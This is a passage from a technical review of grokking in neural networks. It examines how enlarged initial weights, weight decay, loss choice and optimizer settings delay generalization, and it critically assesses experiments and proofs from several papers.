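Musat's two-weight model adds correctly only if u = v = 1. Adding a third weight k that has no effect on the output shows how such an arm arises. At norm 2, the weights (u, v, k) = (1, 1, √2) fit the training example and add correctly, while (0, 2, 0) fit it equally well but have a test loss of 2. A continuous range of weights between them also fits perfectly, so the test loss at norm 2 has no single value without a rule for choosing among them.

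The starting weights determine which solution training reaches at a given norm. Each gradient step changes u and v by the same amount and leaves k unchanged, and the rescaling multiplies all three weights by the same factor, so the ratio of u − v to k stays at its starting value. If u − v equals k at the start, the final test loss at norm w is (w² − 2)/3.

| Weight norm | Lowest test loss among perfect fits | Test loss reached if u − v = k at the start | Highest test loss among perfect fits |
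|---|---|---|---|
| √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.33 | 7 |

Test loss, in the third column, rises with the norm, although a perfect solution exists at every norm in the table. It rises because u and v are initialized randomly, and training at a large norm never removes the initial difference between them. If they started equal, test loss would be zero at every norm.

Something like this may happen in real networks, because every run on the right arm starts from enlarged random weights and must stay at that norm, which favours lazy training. The measured curves would then look the same but show how badly lazy training generalizes on each task.

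The measurements show that, when training starts from random weights and the dataset is small, a low training loss at a large norm gives little assurance of a low test loss. The same mismatch appears in the transformer on modular addition, up to α = 4. The U-shaped test loss curve is also useful for prediction, even if its cause is in doubt. It implies that grokking should appear on datasets where it does not ordinarily occur, such as MNIST, when the training set is small and the starting weights are several times larger than usual.

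## Inducing grokking by enlarging the initial weights

The weight norm explanation predicts that a network that does not normally grok will do so if it starts with large enough weights. Liu and colleagues tested this on an artificial task, handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules. Other researchers enlarged the starting weights of networks that learn modular addition. Those networks grok without this change, so the researchers tested whether larger weights lengthen the delay.

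### The MNIST recipe

With standard initial weights, a network trained on MNIST digits reaches low test error soon after low training error. Liu and colleagues induced grokking in it with the following settings.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training set | 1,000 images, drawn at random from 60,000 |
| Network | Three layers of weights, 200 ReLU units per hidden layer |
| Loss | Squared error against one-hot targets |
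| Training method | AdamW, η = 0.001, batches of 200 images |
| Starting weights | PyTorch default multiplied by α, with α = 9 in the tests of weight decay |

A one-hot target is a list of ten numbers, with 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. The network quickly fits the 1,000 training images, but its accuracy on other images improves much later. Each pass through the training set takes five steps, so 10,000 steps are 2,000 passes.

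The small training set makes a delay possible. With more images, test error stays low over a wider range of norms, and even a network with enlarged weights generalizes early. Liu and colleagues also found that the time to generalize rises steeply as the training set shrinks toward a critical size, much as Power and colleagues had found for arithmetic.

The large starting weights make the network's initial outputs far too big. Ignoring biases, multiplying the weights in three layers by 9 multiplies the output by 9³ = 729, while the targets are 0 and 1. Small relative changes in such large weights are enough to correct the outputs on 1,000 images, but can leave the outputs on all other images close to random.

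Squared error matters because it penalizes any output that differs from its target of 0 or 1, even when the largest output belongs to the correct digit. With cross-entropy, which rewards a large output for the correct digit, grokking requires much larger starting weights.

If the favourable norm is the norm at standard initialization, the shrinkage formula predicts a delay of ln 9/(ηλ) steps for α = 9. With η = 0.001, that is about 2,200 steps at λ = 1 and 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

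Liu, Kitouni and colleagues had published an earlier version of the experiment in May 2022, with the same kind of network and again 1,000 images. They counted a run as having generalized once its validation accuracy passed 60%, whereas their threshold for arithmetic was 90%. Guessing gives 10%, so 60% is well above chance, but a network could pass while misreading nearly two digits in five. They also varied the weight decay and the learning rate of the last layer. Networks generalized promptly at stronger weight decay, and memorized without later generalizing when both settings were low. Grokking appeared between these two regions.

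### Replications and the meaning of α

Several later papers induced grokking on MNIST in the same way. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) used α = 6 for its grokking runs and α = 1 for its non-grokking runs, in a network of the same size without biases. *Position* (2025) used a four-layer network with weights five times as large as in LeCun initialization, which has a standard deviation of √(1/n) for a unit with n inputs. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Jiang, Voronin and colleagues, 2026) used a two-layer network with α = 8 and 1,000 images. Five more random seeds gave nearly the same curves.

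These values of α are not directly comparable because the papers scale different default initializations. LeCun's standard deviation is √3 times PyTorch's, so five times LeCun is about 8.7 times the PyTorch default, almost the same as Liu and colleagues' α = 9. Jiang and colleagues started from Glorot initialization, which depends on the number of outputs as well as inputs. For their network, its standard deviation is a little over twice PyTorch's, so their α = 8 is about 18 times the PyTorch default.

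*Two Speeds of Learning* used very weak weight decay, with λ = 0.0002 and η = 0.001. With these settings, decay alone needs about 3.5 million steps to halve the norm. In any run that generalizes much sooner, the gradient must have caused most of the change in the weights.

Jiang and colleagues also showed that the delay depends on the training method even when the starting weights are the same. They compared AdamW with the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which uses the curvature of the loss to make progress at similar speeds in all directions. Levenberg–Marquardt shortened the delay at every α they tried, but the network ended with lower test accuracy. When they switched to AdamW after 2,000 steps, the network recovered the lost accuracy. Depending on the method, the weight norm rose, fell or stayed level while the network generalized.

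They interpret the delay as time spent in the lazy regime, where ordinary methods learn some patterns much more slowly than others. The shorter delay supports this view, but the faster method also had lower final accuracy, so it did not by itself produce the same solution sooner. In either case, the starting norm alone does not determine how long the delay lasts.

### Cross-entropy and rounding errors

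After a reviewer suggested that their MNIST result depended on squared error, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with cross-entropy. They needed α = 100 and only 200 training images. Test accuracy rose to 30–40% early, stayed there for a long time and then climbed to about 75%. They still call this grokking, although the network was well above chance before the plateau.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced the pattern, with a plateau at about 55% and a later rise to 75%, but could not reproduce it with larger training sets. Their computed training loss was exactly zero during the plateau. Cross-entropy depends on the gap between the output for the correct class and the others, and in standard 32-bit arithmetic it rounds to zero once that gap exceeds about 17. Multiplying three layers of weights by 100 makes the initial outputs a million times larger than usual, so the gaps on correctly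 classified images can easily exceed 17.

The gradient then disappears and only weight decay still changes the weights, which is the assumption behind the shrinkage formula. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) also attributes the plateau to rounding errors, which block further learning until weight decay reduces them. The norm controls the delay here, but only because the computer rounds a small loss to zero. With exact arithmetic, a weak gradient would remain.

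The same paper reports that most deeper networks, and most networks trained with cross-entropy, did not generalize without regularization at standard initial weights, and no value of α made them grok. Enlarging the weights could delay generalization but not cause it. The paper finds grokking without regularization only in some shallow networks and attributes it to squared error, which stops the network from lowering its loss simply by inflating its outputs.

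A late drop in test loss can also be misleading. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) combined large starting weights with weak weight decay in a model with more parameters than training examples. As the weight norm fell, the model's huge outputs became small and the test loss dropped abruptly, but the model had not learned the task. Accuracy is therefore better evidence of grokking than loss when the starting weights are large.

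### An artificial task, film reviews and molecules

The results on the artificial task match the theory most cleanly. Liu and colleagues trained the student network for 100,000 steps to imitate its teacher, using a learning rate of 0.0003, and counted an answer as correct if its error was below 0.01.

| Starting weights | λ = 0 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | Fast generalization | Fast generalization | Fast generalization |
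| α = 2 | No generalization | Grokking | Faster generalization |

With uniform decay, the formula predicts that a network starting at twice the favourable norm will take about 2,300 steps to decay to that norm at λ = 1 and 77,000 at λ = 0.03, the latter just fitting within the run. In a finer sweep at α = 2, the time to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on λ, while the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. This fits the explanation, but the task suits it unusually well because the teacher has standard weights. The strict cutoff for a correct answer can also make a gradual improvement look sudden.

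The effect was weak for film reviews. Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, on 1,000 IMDb reviews with α = 6 and weight decay λ = 1. It fitted the training reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000. At a learning rate of η = 0.001, decay alone would have reduced the norm from 6 to about 2.2 times its standard value by that step. Accuracy rose less sharply than it did for digits or arithmetic. The comparison run generalized early, but it used both α = 1 and no weight decay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting weights.

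The result for molecules is harder to explain by weight decay. The network in this experiment predicts how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons. With 200 training molecules from the QM9 database and α = 3, its test loss fell sharply at around 10,000 steps, while a network with standard initial weights showed no such delay. Neither run used weight decay, so the shrinkage formula predicts an infinite delay.

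Liu and colleagues conclude that some implicit regularization must have been at work, but they infer this from the drop in loss, not from a measured fall in the norm. Like Power and colleagues' run without decay, this exception makes the explanation hard to refute. The result supports a link between large starting weights and delay, but not the claim that decay sets the length of the delay. Lazy training could explain the result without any fall in the norm. Jiang and colleagues' MNIST network also grokked with plain Adam, without decay. The QM9 evidence is limited, however, because it consists of a fall in loss, which could partly reflect oversized outputs becoming smaller.

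### Modular addition with the last layer at zero

To study the effect of α on modular addition in a simple setting, Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on 40% of the addition table for p = 97. They used cross-entropy loss and full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001. This method uses every training example at every step, so it has no randomness from batch sampling, and it doesn't rescale updates as Adam does. At α = 1, which is standard He initialization, the network reached 100% training accuracy within a million steps, while its test accuracy was still near chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% after roughly ten million steps.

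Raising α from 1 to 100 delayed the jump further. The shrinkage formula predicts an additional delay of ln 100/(ηλ), or about 23 million steps.

Lyu and colleagues set all the second-layer weights to zero before training, so the network's starting output is zero for any α. The longer delay therefore cannot come from training first having to undo a large initial error. Without this step, α = 100 in both layers would multiply the starting outputs by about 10,000, giving every training example a huge random output and making training unstable.

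Large first-layer weights still make the network lazy, as a single unit with output v × max(0, u × x) shows. Suppose x = 1, v starts at zero, and the output must reach 1. Without weight decay, very small gradient steps leave u² − v² unchanged.

| Starting u | Final u | Final v | Change in u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 27% |
| 100 | 100.0000005 | 0.01 | Less than one part in 100 million |

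With u = 100, the second layer does all the fitting and the first layer hardly changes. In a full network, the first layer would keep its random features, which are little use for unseen sums. The experiment thus separates the effect of the weights from that of a large starting output, but not the effect of the norm from that of lazy training.

*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) also found that larger starting weights delay grokking, but some of its runs show that the distribution of the weights matters as well as their overall size. In these runs, all the starting weights were drawn from a positive interval, such as 0.4 to 0.8. Moving the interval further from zero increases the norm. For example, weights spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8 have a root-mean-square size of 0.61, compared with 0.23 for weights between 0 and 0.4. Yet larger shifts shortened the gap between the rise in training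 accuracy and the rise in test accuracy, until the shifts became so large that they limited test accuracy.

A large norm does not always prevent early generalization. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) trained a network like Lyu and colleagues' with 250 hidden units, α = 8, the last layer initialized to zero and no weight decay. They held the norm constant throughout, and the network still generalized, with a shorter delay than a comparison network trained with weak decay. Their learning rate of 0.03 may have helped, since larger weights need larger steps to change direction at the same speed.

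### Very small starting weights

The opposite experiment shrinks the starting weights. In the artificial task, halving them made the student generalize quickly at every weight decay. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, did the same for modular addition with a two-layer network whose hidden units square their inputs. As they reduced α below 1, the gap between the training and test curves narrowed, and at the smallest scales it disappeared.

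They saw this in two versions of the task. In one, the network chose the answer from p classes. In the other, with p = 47, it received three numbers a, b and c and had to indicate whether a + b equals c modulo p. In the second version, closing the gap also slowed the improvement in both training and test accuracy.

The network's structure explains this slowdown. Its output is homogeneous of order 3, so multiplying all the weights by 0.1 divides the output by 1,000. Changing any one weight also affects the output 100 times less, which makes the gradients very weak at first. Grokking thus disappears partly because the network memorizes more slowly, and a smaller gap between memorization and generalization does not necessarily mean that the network generalizes in fewer steps.

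Two explanations predict this result. In the weight norm explanation, a network that starts below the favourable norm reaches it while still learning the training data. Mohamadi and colleagues argue instead that very small weights must grow a lot to fit the data, which takes the network out of the lazy regime before it can memorize. As evidence, they measured how the network's response to small weight changes evolved during training. In networks that grokked, this response changed far more after the network had fitted the training data than before. This shows that feature learning came late, but it doesn't rule out the weight norm explanation, because features can change while the norm falls.

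### Testing whether the delay is proportional to 1/λ

Liu and colleagues tested the predicted relation on modular addition, using Nanda and colleagues' transformer, and on MNIST, using α = 9 and 1,000 images.

On modular addition, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to λ over roughly two orders of magnitude. Some random seeds consistently took longer than others, but the relation held for each seed. So the starting weights affect the length of the delay without changing how it depends on λ. On MNIST, the relation held only for λ between about 0.1 and 1.

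Above that range, strong decay interferes with fitting the data. At each step, Adam moves a weight by at most roughly η, while decay shrinks it by ηλ times its value. The two balance when the weight is about 1/λ. Mohamadi and colleagues cite a proof by Xie and Li that full-batch AdamW can settle only where no weight exceeds this limit. At λ = 50 the limit is 0.02, but PyTorch initializes a 200-unit layer with weights as large as about 0.07. In Clauw and colleagues' experiments on modular addition, networks with λ = 10 and λ = 50 never grokked.

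Below λ = 0.1, the MNIST network generalized sooner than the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues suggest that implicit regularization helps reduce the norm. Suppose, for illustration, that it shrinks the weights as fast as an extra decay of 0.05 would. With α = 9 and η = 0.001, the predicted delays are as follows.

| λ | Steps with decay alone | Steps with the extra shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,197 | 2,093 |
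| 0.1 | 21,972 | 14,648 |
| 0.01 | 219,722 | 36,620 |

The extra shrinkage hardly matters at λ = 1 but dominates at λ = 0.01, so the delay stops growing in proportion to 1/λ. Any other process that leads to generalization at a rate independent of λ, including feature learning that does not lower the norm, would produce the same flattening. The MNIST curve alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

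The choice of loss probably explains why the relation holds further down on modular addition. The transformer was trained with cross-entropy, and without decay that loss may lead to generalization only very slowly. Lyu and colleagues showed this by training their two-layer network with λ = 0 and raising the learning rate as the loss fell. The network eventually generalized, but test accuracy rose from near zero to 100% only as training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates, went from 10^100 to 10^10,000. No run at a constant learning rate could last that long. Squared error on MNIST evidently allows faster generalization.

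Later sweeps confirm that more weight decay shortens the delay only up to a point. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained networks for up to 400,000 steps and found the shortest delay for a transformer at λ = 5. Even below that value, the delay was not strictly inversely proportional to λ. At λ = 1 it was 1.83 times as long as at λ = 5, whereas inverse proportionality would make it five times as long.

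For a four-layer network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, the best λ was 5,000 times smaller than for the transformer. But the four-layer network's learning rate η was 30 times larger, so decay shrank its weights only about 170 times less per step. Much of the apparent disagreement between papers about "strong" and "weak" decay comes from reporting λ without η.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measured how often a network groks instead of how long it takes. Its network had only 12,000 parameters and learned addition modulo 10 from 80 of the 100 pairs.

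| λ | Share of runs that grokked | Mean best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1 | 0% | 2% |

The paper describes ten runs per setting, although 27% cannot come from exactly ten. The sweep shows that weight decay affects whether a network generalizes at all. An average delay calculated only from successful runs would miss this effect, especially at weak decay, where most runs fail.

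### Small datasets and ordinary training

These experiments show that enlarging the initial weights can cause a long delay in networks that would otherwise generalize promptly, if the training set is small and the network can reach a generalizing solution. They do not show that every case of grokking has this cause. Modular addition groks at standard initial weights, and Liu and colleagues call their method "a bit artificial" as an explanation of why it differs from the other tasks in this way. The effect also weakens as datasets grow, and they expect none on the full IMDb dataset or on large QM9 training sets.

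An early reader of *Omnigrok* objected more broadly in an online forum that large language models typically go through a very large body of text only once or a few times, whereas grokking experiments repeat a tiny training set thousands of times. Lyu and colleagues trained their network on every training pair about ten million times before it generalized. Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had seen no clear grokking in large language models. They suggested that language may have no tidy representation to find, and that a pretrained model does not have to learn its representations from scratch.

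A simpler reason to expect no delay is the number of passes over the data. In a single pass, the model has not seen each example before training on it, so its accuracy just before the update measures performance on new data. The training and test curves are then nearly the same, and a long delay between them can appear only if the model sees examples repeatedly.

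## Proofs of a delayed switch in simplified models

Experiments show that enlarging the initial weights can cause grokking, but not why a network should generalize once its weights have shrunk. Several papers explain this with proofs for models simple enough to analyse. In most of these models the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ), as Liu and colleagues predicted. The norm plays a different role in each proof, and in one model it rises while test accuracy improves.

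### Large weights that shrink without turning

Lyu and colleagues analyse networks that are homogeneous of order L and smooth in their weights. ReLU networks are not smooth, so the theorem does not strictly cover the network they trained on modular addition. The starting weights are a fixed vector multiplied by a large factor α, the starting output is zero for every input, and the weight decay λ is small. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps.

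Decay alone would shrink the starting weights to r times the fixed vector after t steps, where r = αe^(−ηλt). The actual weights can be written as r × (fixed vector + δ), where δ measures how far training has turned them. Because the starting output is zero and the network is homogeneous of degree L, the output is approximately r^L times a linear function of δ. For example, if L = 2 and fitting the data requires an output of 1, which δ = 1 would produce at r = 1, then δ = 0.0001 is enough at r = 100 and δ = 0.01 at r = 10.

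While r is large, a tiny change in the weights' direction is enough to fit the training data, and the weights follow αe^(−ηλt) times their starting direction. The network's features stay as they were at random initialization. Training finds a kernel predictor, the linear model on those features that fits the data with the smallest coefficients or, in classification, the widest margin. In ordinary lazy training the weights barely move, but here their norm can fall by a factor of a thousand while the network remains a kernel predictor.

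The approximation breaks down near r = 1, where the required change in the weights is as large as the starting vector. The weights reach this point after about ln α/(ηλ) steps. This is the shrinkage formula of Liu and colleagues with α in place of w₀/w_c, but here the norm matters because it determines when lazy training ends. The proof does not rely on a shell of good solutions.

Training can then settle only where the gradient of the loss and weight decay cancel out. When decay is weak, this is the first-order condition for the smallest norm among all weights that fit the data. In classification, it is the first-order condition for the widest margin, now with features that can change. Lyu and colleagues prove that the weights approach a point satisfying this condition, though that point may not be the true optimum.

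The theorem also explains why the change can look sudden. In the limit of large α, the network is still a kernel predictor at time 0.99 ln α/(ηλ), and it comes close to a minimum-norm or maximum-margin candidate before time 1.01 ln α/(ηλ). The same holds if 0.99 and 1.01 are replaced by any fixed constants just below and above 1.

### Filling in a multiplication table

In one example of both phases, Lyu and colleagues trained a model to complete a 97 × 97 table in which the cell in row i and column j holds ij/97². The multiplication is ordinary, not modular. They trained it on 5% of the cells, about 470. The model's output is the matrix UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are 97 × 97 weight matrices that both start at α times the identity matrix.

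Near this initialization, changing the weight in row i and column j of U affects only the cell (i, j) and its mirror image (j, i). The model can therefore store each observed cell in separate weights. Lyu and colleagues prove that it does so in the kernel regime and fills every other cell with zero, except the mirror images of observed cells.

The minimum-norm solution is very different because minimizing the squared norm of U and V amounts to minimizing the sum of the output matrix's singular values, which favours matrices built from a few patterns. The multiplication table needs just one pattern, since every row is a multiple of the same row, so a small sample of cells can determine the rest.

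With α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the model fitted the observed cells in about 10 steps, and its test loss dropped after about a million. The formula gives

ln 10/(0.1 × 0.0001) ≈ 230,000 steps,

which is too short by a factor of about four. The theorem concerns the limit of large α, where any fixed multiple of 1/(ηλ) is negligible beside ln α/(ηλ). Here 1/(ηλ) is 100,000 steps and ln α is only 2.3, so a few extra multiples of 100,000 steps, spent turning the weights after they have shrunk, dominate the total. For ln α to reach 23, α would have to be 10 billion. At the values of α that experimenters use, the formula is a guide to how the delay scales and a poor guide to its length.

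A separate theorem guarantees that the model eventually recovers the table almost exactly if it sees enough cells and starts with a small random disturbance. The theorem does not bound how long this takes, so it cannot be fully combined with the proof of a sharp switch.

### When shrinkage destroys generalization

The theorem does not imply that the minimum-norm solution generalizes better than the kernel predictor. Lyu and colleagues show that either can generalize better, using a linear classifier in which the coefficient of input x_k is u_k² − v_k².

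Setting u_k = √c and v_k = 0 produces a positive coefficient c with the smallest possible increase in the squared norm, which is c. Minimizing the weight norm therefore minimizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, which favours classifiers that use few inputs. The kernel predictor instead minimizes the sum of the squared coefficients, which spreads small coefficients over many inputs.

In one experiment, only 3 of 100,000 input features determined the label, and the network trained on 256 examples. In theory, ignoring constants, the kernel predictor needs about 300,000 examples to generalize and the late solution needs about 100. The network fitted its training data early without generalizing, and its test accuracy later jumped to 100%.

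That network started with a weight norm of 128. Spread over 200,000 weights, this is about 0.29 per weight, so ln α would be negative if α were measured against weights of size 1. The network was still lazy, because tiny changes in 100,000 coefficients add up to a large change in output. No universal size makes weights "large", and the formula determines how much longer the wait becomes as α grows.

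Lyu and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, in which they separated two classes by a wide gap along a random direction in the input space. A classifier for these data should rely a little on each of many inputs, as the kernel predictor does. Trained on 32 examples, the network quickly reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. After much longer training, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the level of guessing. They call this delayed drop "misgrokking".

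The same kind of network and the same shrinkage thus produced grokking on one dataset and its reverse on the other. A small norm helped only when the functions that the network can represent with a small norm resembled the true rule. Any claim that generalizing solutions have smaller norms therefore needs an assumption about the task.

### A slow drift that does not need large weights

Boursier and colleagues prove a two-phase result without assuming homogeneity or large starting weights. They show that, in the limit of weak decay, training first follows the path it would take with no decay and arrives at a set of fitted solutions. It then moves along that set in the direction that lowers the norm fastest, as in Musat's two-weight model. This second phase takes a time of order 1/λ, or 1/(ηλ) steps.

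The proof instead requires that the loss be smooth, that the fitted solutions form a smooth surface with the loss curving upward on all sides, and that the weights stay bounded when training runs without decay. The last condition excludes classifiers that separate their training data under cross-entropy, because their weights grow without bound. Most of the transformers in the grokking literature are classifiers of this kind.

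The slow phase does not require large starting weights, but they can determine whether it is noticeable. In linear regression, the first phase does not change any part of the starting weights that has no effect on the training predictions, and the slow phase then removes that part. If the starting weights are small, as in the small-weight run of Musat's model, almost no test error remains for the slow phase to remove, so it causes no visible delay.

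Boursier and colleagues' experiments also start with fairly large weights. In one, a model completes a 20 × 20 matrix, built from three patterns, from half of its cells. The model's 400 weights start with a standard deviation of 1, which gives the initial output entries a standard deviation of about 3. With λ = 0.001, the weight norm began to fall at around time 1/λ = 1,000, and by about 10,000 the completed matrix matched the true one.

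In another experiment, a network of 100 ReLU units was trained to fit 10 points. Every starting weight was drawn with a standard deviation of 2, about 14 times the value He initialization would give the output layer. The network first fitted the points with a complicated curve and much later found a simpler one with few bends, but this experiment falls outside the theorem because it uses ReLU units. Under the theorem, the drift does not require large starting weights, but the demonstrations do not show how strong the drift would be from small ones.

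### Momentum and directions hidden from the training data

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, calculates the slow phase exactly, step by step, for models that are linear in their weights and trained with squared error. The calculation separates three kinds of change to the weights: those that alter predictions on the training data, those that alter predictions only on new data, and those that alter no predictions. After the model has fitted its training data, slow improvement on new data can come only from the second kind.

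The gradient of the training loss is exactly zero in these hidden directions, so only weight decay acts on them. The pure-shrinkage formula therefore holds for the hidden error, but not for the norm as a whole. Kim's test model has 60 weights, with 8 directions that affect the training predictions, 12 that affect only new predictions, and 40 that affect neither. With random starting weights, those 40 directions contain about two-thirds of the squared norm on average, and this portion has no effect on generalization.

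Kim confirmed this by intervening during training. Multiplying the error in the 12 hidden directions by 10 left all training predictions unchanged and delayed generalization by about 1,100 steps, as calculated. Changes along the 40 irrelevant directions affected neither training nor test predictions. These interventions check exact algebra and are not independent evidence about neural networks, but they show that two models with the same norm can need very different amounts of further training to generalize.

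Kim's law also includes momentum, a common addition to gradient descent. At each step the optimizer repeats a fraction β of the previous step and adds the new gradient step. If the decay is part of the gradient, as with an L2 penalty, each pull toward zero is repeated at strengths β, β², β³ and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − β) times the original pull. The number of steps for the hidden error to fall from a starting size to a chosen threshold is therefore approximately

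((1 − β)/(ηλ)) × ln(starting size/threshold).

With decoupled decay, which acts on the weights directly, momentum does not amplify the decay and the factor 1 − β disappears. For β = 0.95, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.002, the hidden error shrinks by a factor of e in about 480 steps with coupled decay and in about 10,000 with decoupled decay. Momentum still speeds up fitting the training data in both cases, so decoupling widens the gap between memorizing and generalizing. Two papers that report the same η and λ can differ twentyfold in their delays for this reason alone. Kim's proof does not extend to Adam or AdamW.

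To test the scaling in a real network, Kim trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 17, starting from weights five times the standard size. With η = 0.2, λ = 0.0003 and β = 0.9, the network fitted the training pairs after about 400 steps and passed 90% test accuracy after about 10,500. Weight decay alone would shrink the weights to the standard norm in only about 2,700 steps. Across a grid of 27 settings, the time to reach 90% was nearly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with an exponent of 1.01. The exponent comes from one random seed and omits the runs that did not reach 90% in time.

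The prediction matched the exponent better than it matched the other measurements. Test loss approached its final value at a rate within 25% of the prediction, but the hidden error, measured in directions fixed at step 2,000, fell several times more slowly. Kim attributes this to changes in the network's features, which altered the hidden directions. So a delay can scale as 1/(ηλ) even when the calculation that predicts this scaling no longer describes the network accurately.

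### A logarithmic law and its 293 runs

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong and colleagues apply the shrinkage argument directly to transformers. Under their law, the delay is proportional to log(V₁/V₂)/(ηλ), where V₁ is the network's squared norm when it has memorized its data and V₂ is its squared norm after it has generalized. The law does not specify the constant of proportionality.

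The proof assumes much of what an explanation should establish: that the training gradient is zero once the network has fitted its data, that memorizing solutions have larger norms than generalizing ones, and that test loss stays high until the norm falls. It also treats the network as linear in its weights near a fitted solution. The paper estimates that this requires a width far above 2,000, but the transformer's width was 128. Truong and colleagues argue that the estimate is too strict because the recorded norms follow an exponential curve almost perfectly, but a smooth fall in the norm does not show that the network is linear.

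The runs are more informative than the proof. Of the 293 runs, 258 were on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity, where the label depends on whether three particular bits contain an odd number of ones. In one experiment, Truong and colleagues varied λ with η = 0.001 and ten seeds per value of λ. They multiplied each delay by λ and divided the result by ln(V₁/V₂), which should give the same number at every λ if the law holds.

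Pure shrinkage fixes what that number should be. The squared norm decays at a rate of 2ηλ, so the adjusted delay should be 1/(2η) = 500. (With the paper's rate of ηλ it would be 1,000.)

| λ | Norm after memorizing | Norm after generalizing | Adjusted delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 116 | 44 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 101 | 31 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 24 | 447 |
| 1 | 51 | 16 | 434 |

The adjusted delays lie within 25% of 500 over a tenfold range of λ, which is good agreement for a formula with no fitted constant. They decrease steadily, so shrinkage does not fully explain the delay, but it accounts for most of it in this transformer.

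The table is further evidence that the favourable norm changes with λ. At λ = 1 the networks must have passed through a norm of 44, the final norm at λ = 0.1, soon after memorizing and long before they generalized. Because V₂ is known only afterwards, the law is more useful for describing a delay than for forecasting one. Truong and colleagues also tried to forecast the delay from the norm just after memorization, but their forecasts were off by 35% on average and nearly always too long.

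The results are harder to interpret outside the middle range of λ. At λ = 0.01, no network generalized within 15,000 steps, but the runs were too short to test the formula, which predicts a delay of roughly 100,000 steps for a norm ratio like those in the table. At λ = 2, three of ten networks generalized after more than 40,000 steps. Their average squared norm was about 600 both after memorizing and after generalizing, so the formula predicts almost no delay. Unless those networks also memorized very late, something other than a fall in norm delayed generalization.

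The dependence on the learning rate η departs further from the law. Lowering η from 0.002 to 0.0001 should multiply the time to generalize by 20, but the time rose from 840 to about 100,000 steps, a factor of nearly 120. Most of the excess appeared below η = 0.0005. The reported straight-line fit against 1/η still has an R² of 0.92 because the slowest runs dominate the fit.

Comparisons between tasks show the same weakness. At p = 97, the delay was about 3.5 times longer for multiplication than for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the larger norm after memorization, but ln(V₁/V₂) was only about 1.2 times larger, and the norm contracted slightly faster. When they varied p for addition, the measured and calculated delays had a correlation of 0.91, but from p = 53 to p = 127 the calculated delay fell by 40% and the measured delay by 72%. Larger tables also supply more training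 pairs, which independently shorten the delay.

On sparse parity, training and test accuracy rose together in all 15 runs, and the final norm was larger than the norm at memorization. Truong and colleagues count this as confirmation of another of their theorems, that delayed generalization requires the norm to fall. The runs are consistent with the theorem, but they can't establish what a delay requires because none of them had one.

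Networks can grok under plain gradient descent, as Lyu and colleagues' modular-addition network did. Truong and colleagues conclude that grokking needs an optimizer such as AdamW, because none of their networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent ever memorized the data. But they tested this only at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Lyu and colleagues used a decay per step 5,000 times weaker, which left their network ample time to memorize. The failure to memorize therefore reflects the balance between learning and decay at the one setting Truong and colleagues tested.

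### Late generalization while the norm rises

Gning and Dohmatob prove that a useful but weak feature in the data can also cause a delay. In their setup, each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one useful input equal to εy, and d other inputs of pure noise. The useful input determines the label perfectly, however small ε is. The model's output is u × v × (useful input) plus a weighted sum of the noise inputs, and the loss is squared error.

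The noise inputs are unrelated to the label, but with 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, the model quickly finds accidental patterns that predict the correct sign for nearly all the training labels. The useful input contributes c = εuv to the correct answer, and c grows slowly because a small ε makes the gradients on u and v small. Training accuracy is therefore high early, but test accuracy rises only later, as c grows.

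The delayed switch does not require weight decay. Because there are fewer noise inputs (d) than examples (n), the noise can't fit the labels exactly, and about 1 − d/n of the initial training loss remains, which is 10% in this case. The remaining loss keeps producing a gradient toward the useful feature. If the noise inputs outnumber the examples, they can fit all the labels exactly, the gradient disappears, and test accuracy stays at 50%.

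Weight decay hinders generalization in this model. It limits the final value of c to about 1 − λ/(ε(1 − d/n)), or zero if that is negative, while 95% test accuracy requires c ≈ 0.83. For ε = 0.01 and an initial c of 0.01, the formulas of Gning and Dohmatob give the following times (in steps multiplied by η).

| λ | Final c | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 3,900 |
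| 0.00015 | 0.85 | 4,800 |
| 0.001 | 0 | Never |

Increasing the decay lengthens the wait and eventually prevents success, whereas in the shrinkage account it shortens the wait until it interferes with fitting the training data. Making the feature ten times stronger raises the limit on λ tenfold, so how much decay is too much depends on the data.

The norm moves in the opposite direction from the one Liu and colleagues describe. Gning and Dohmatob start u and v at equal values, so each equals √(c/ε). Without decay, u and v therefore grow from 1 to 10 as c goes from 0.01 to 1, while the noise weights reach a norm of about 3 and then shrink to zero. The total weight norm rises from about 3.3 after memorization to about 14 after generalization. The generalizing solution has the larger norm because a weak input needs large weights to have any effect.

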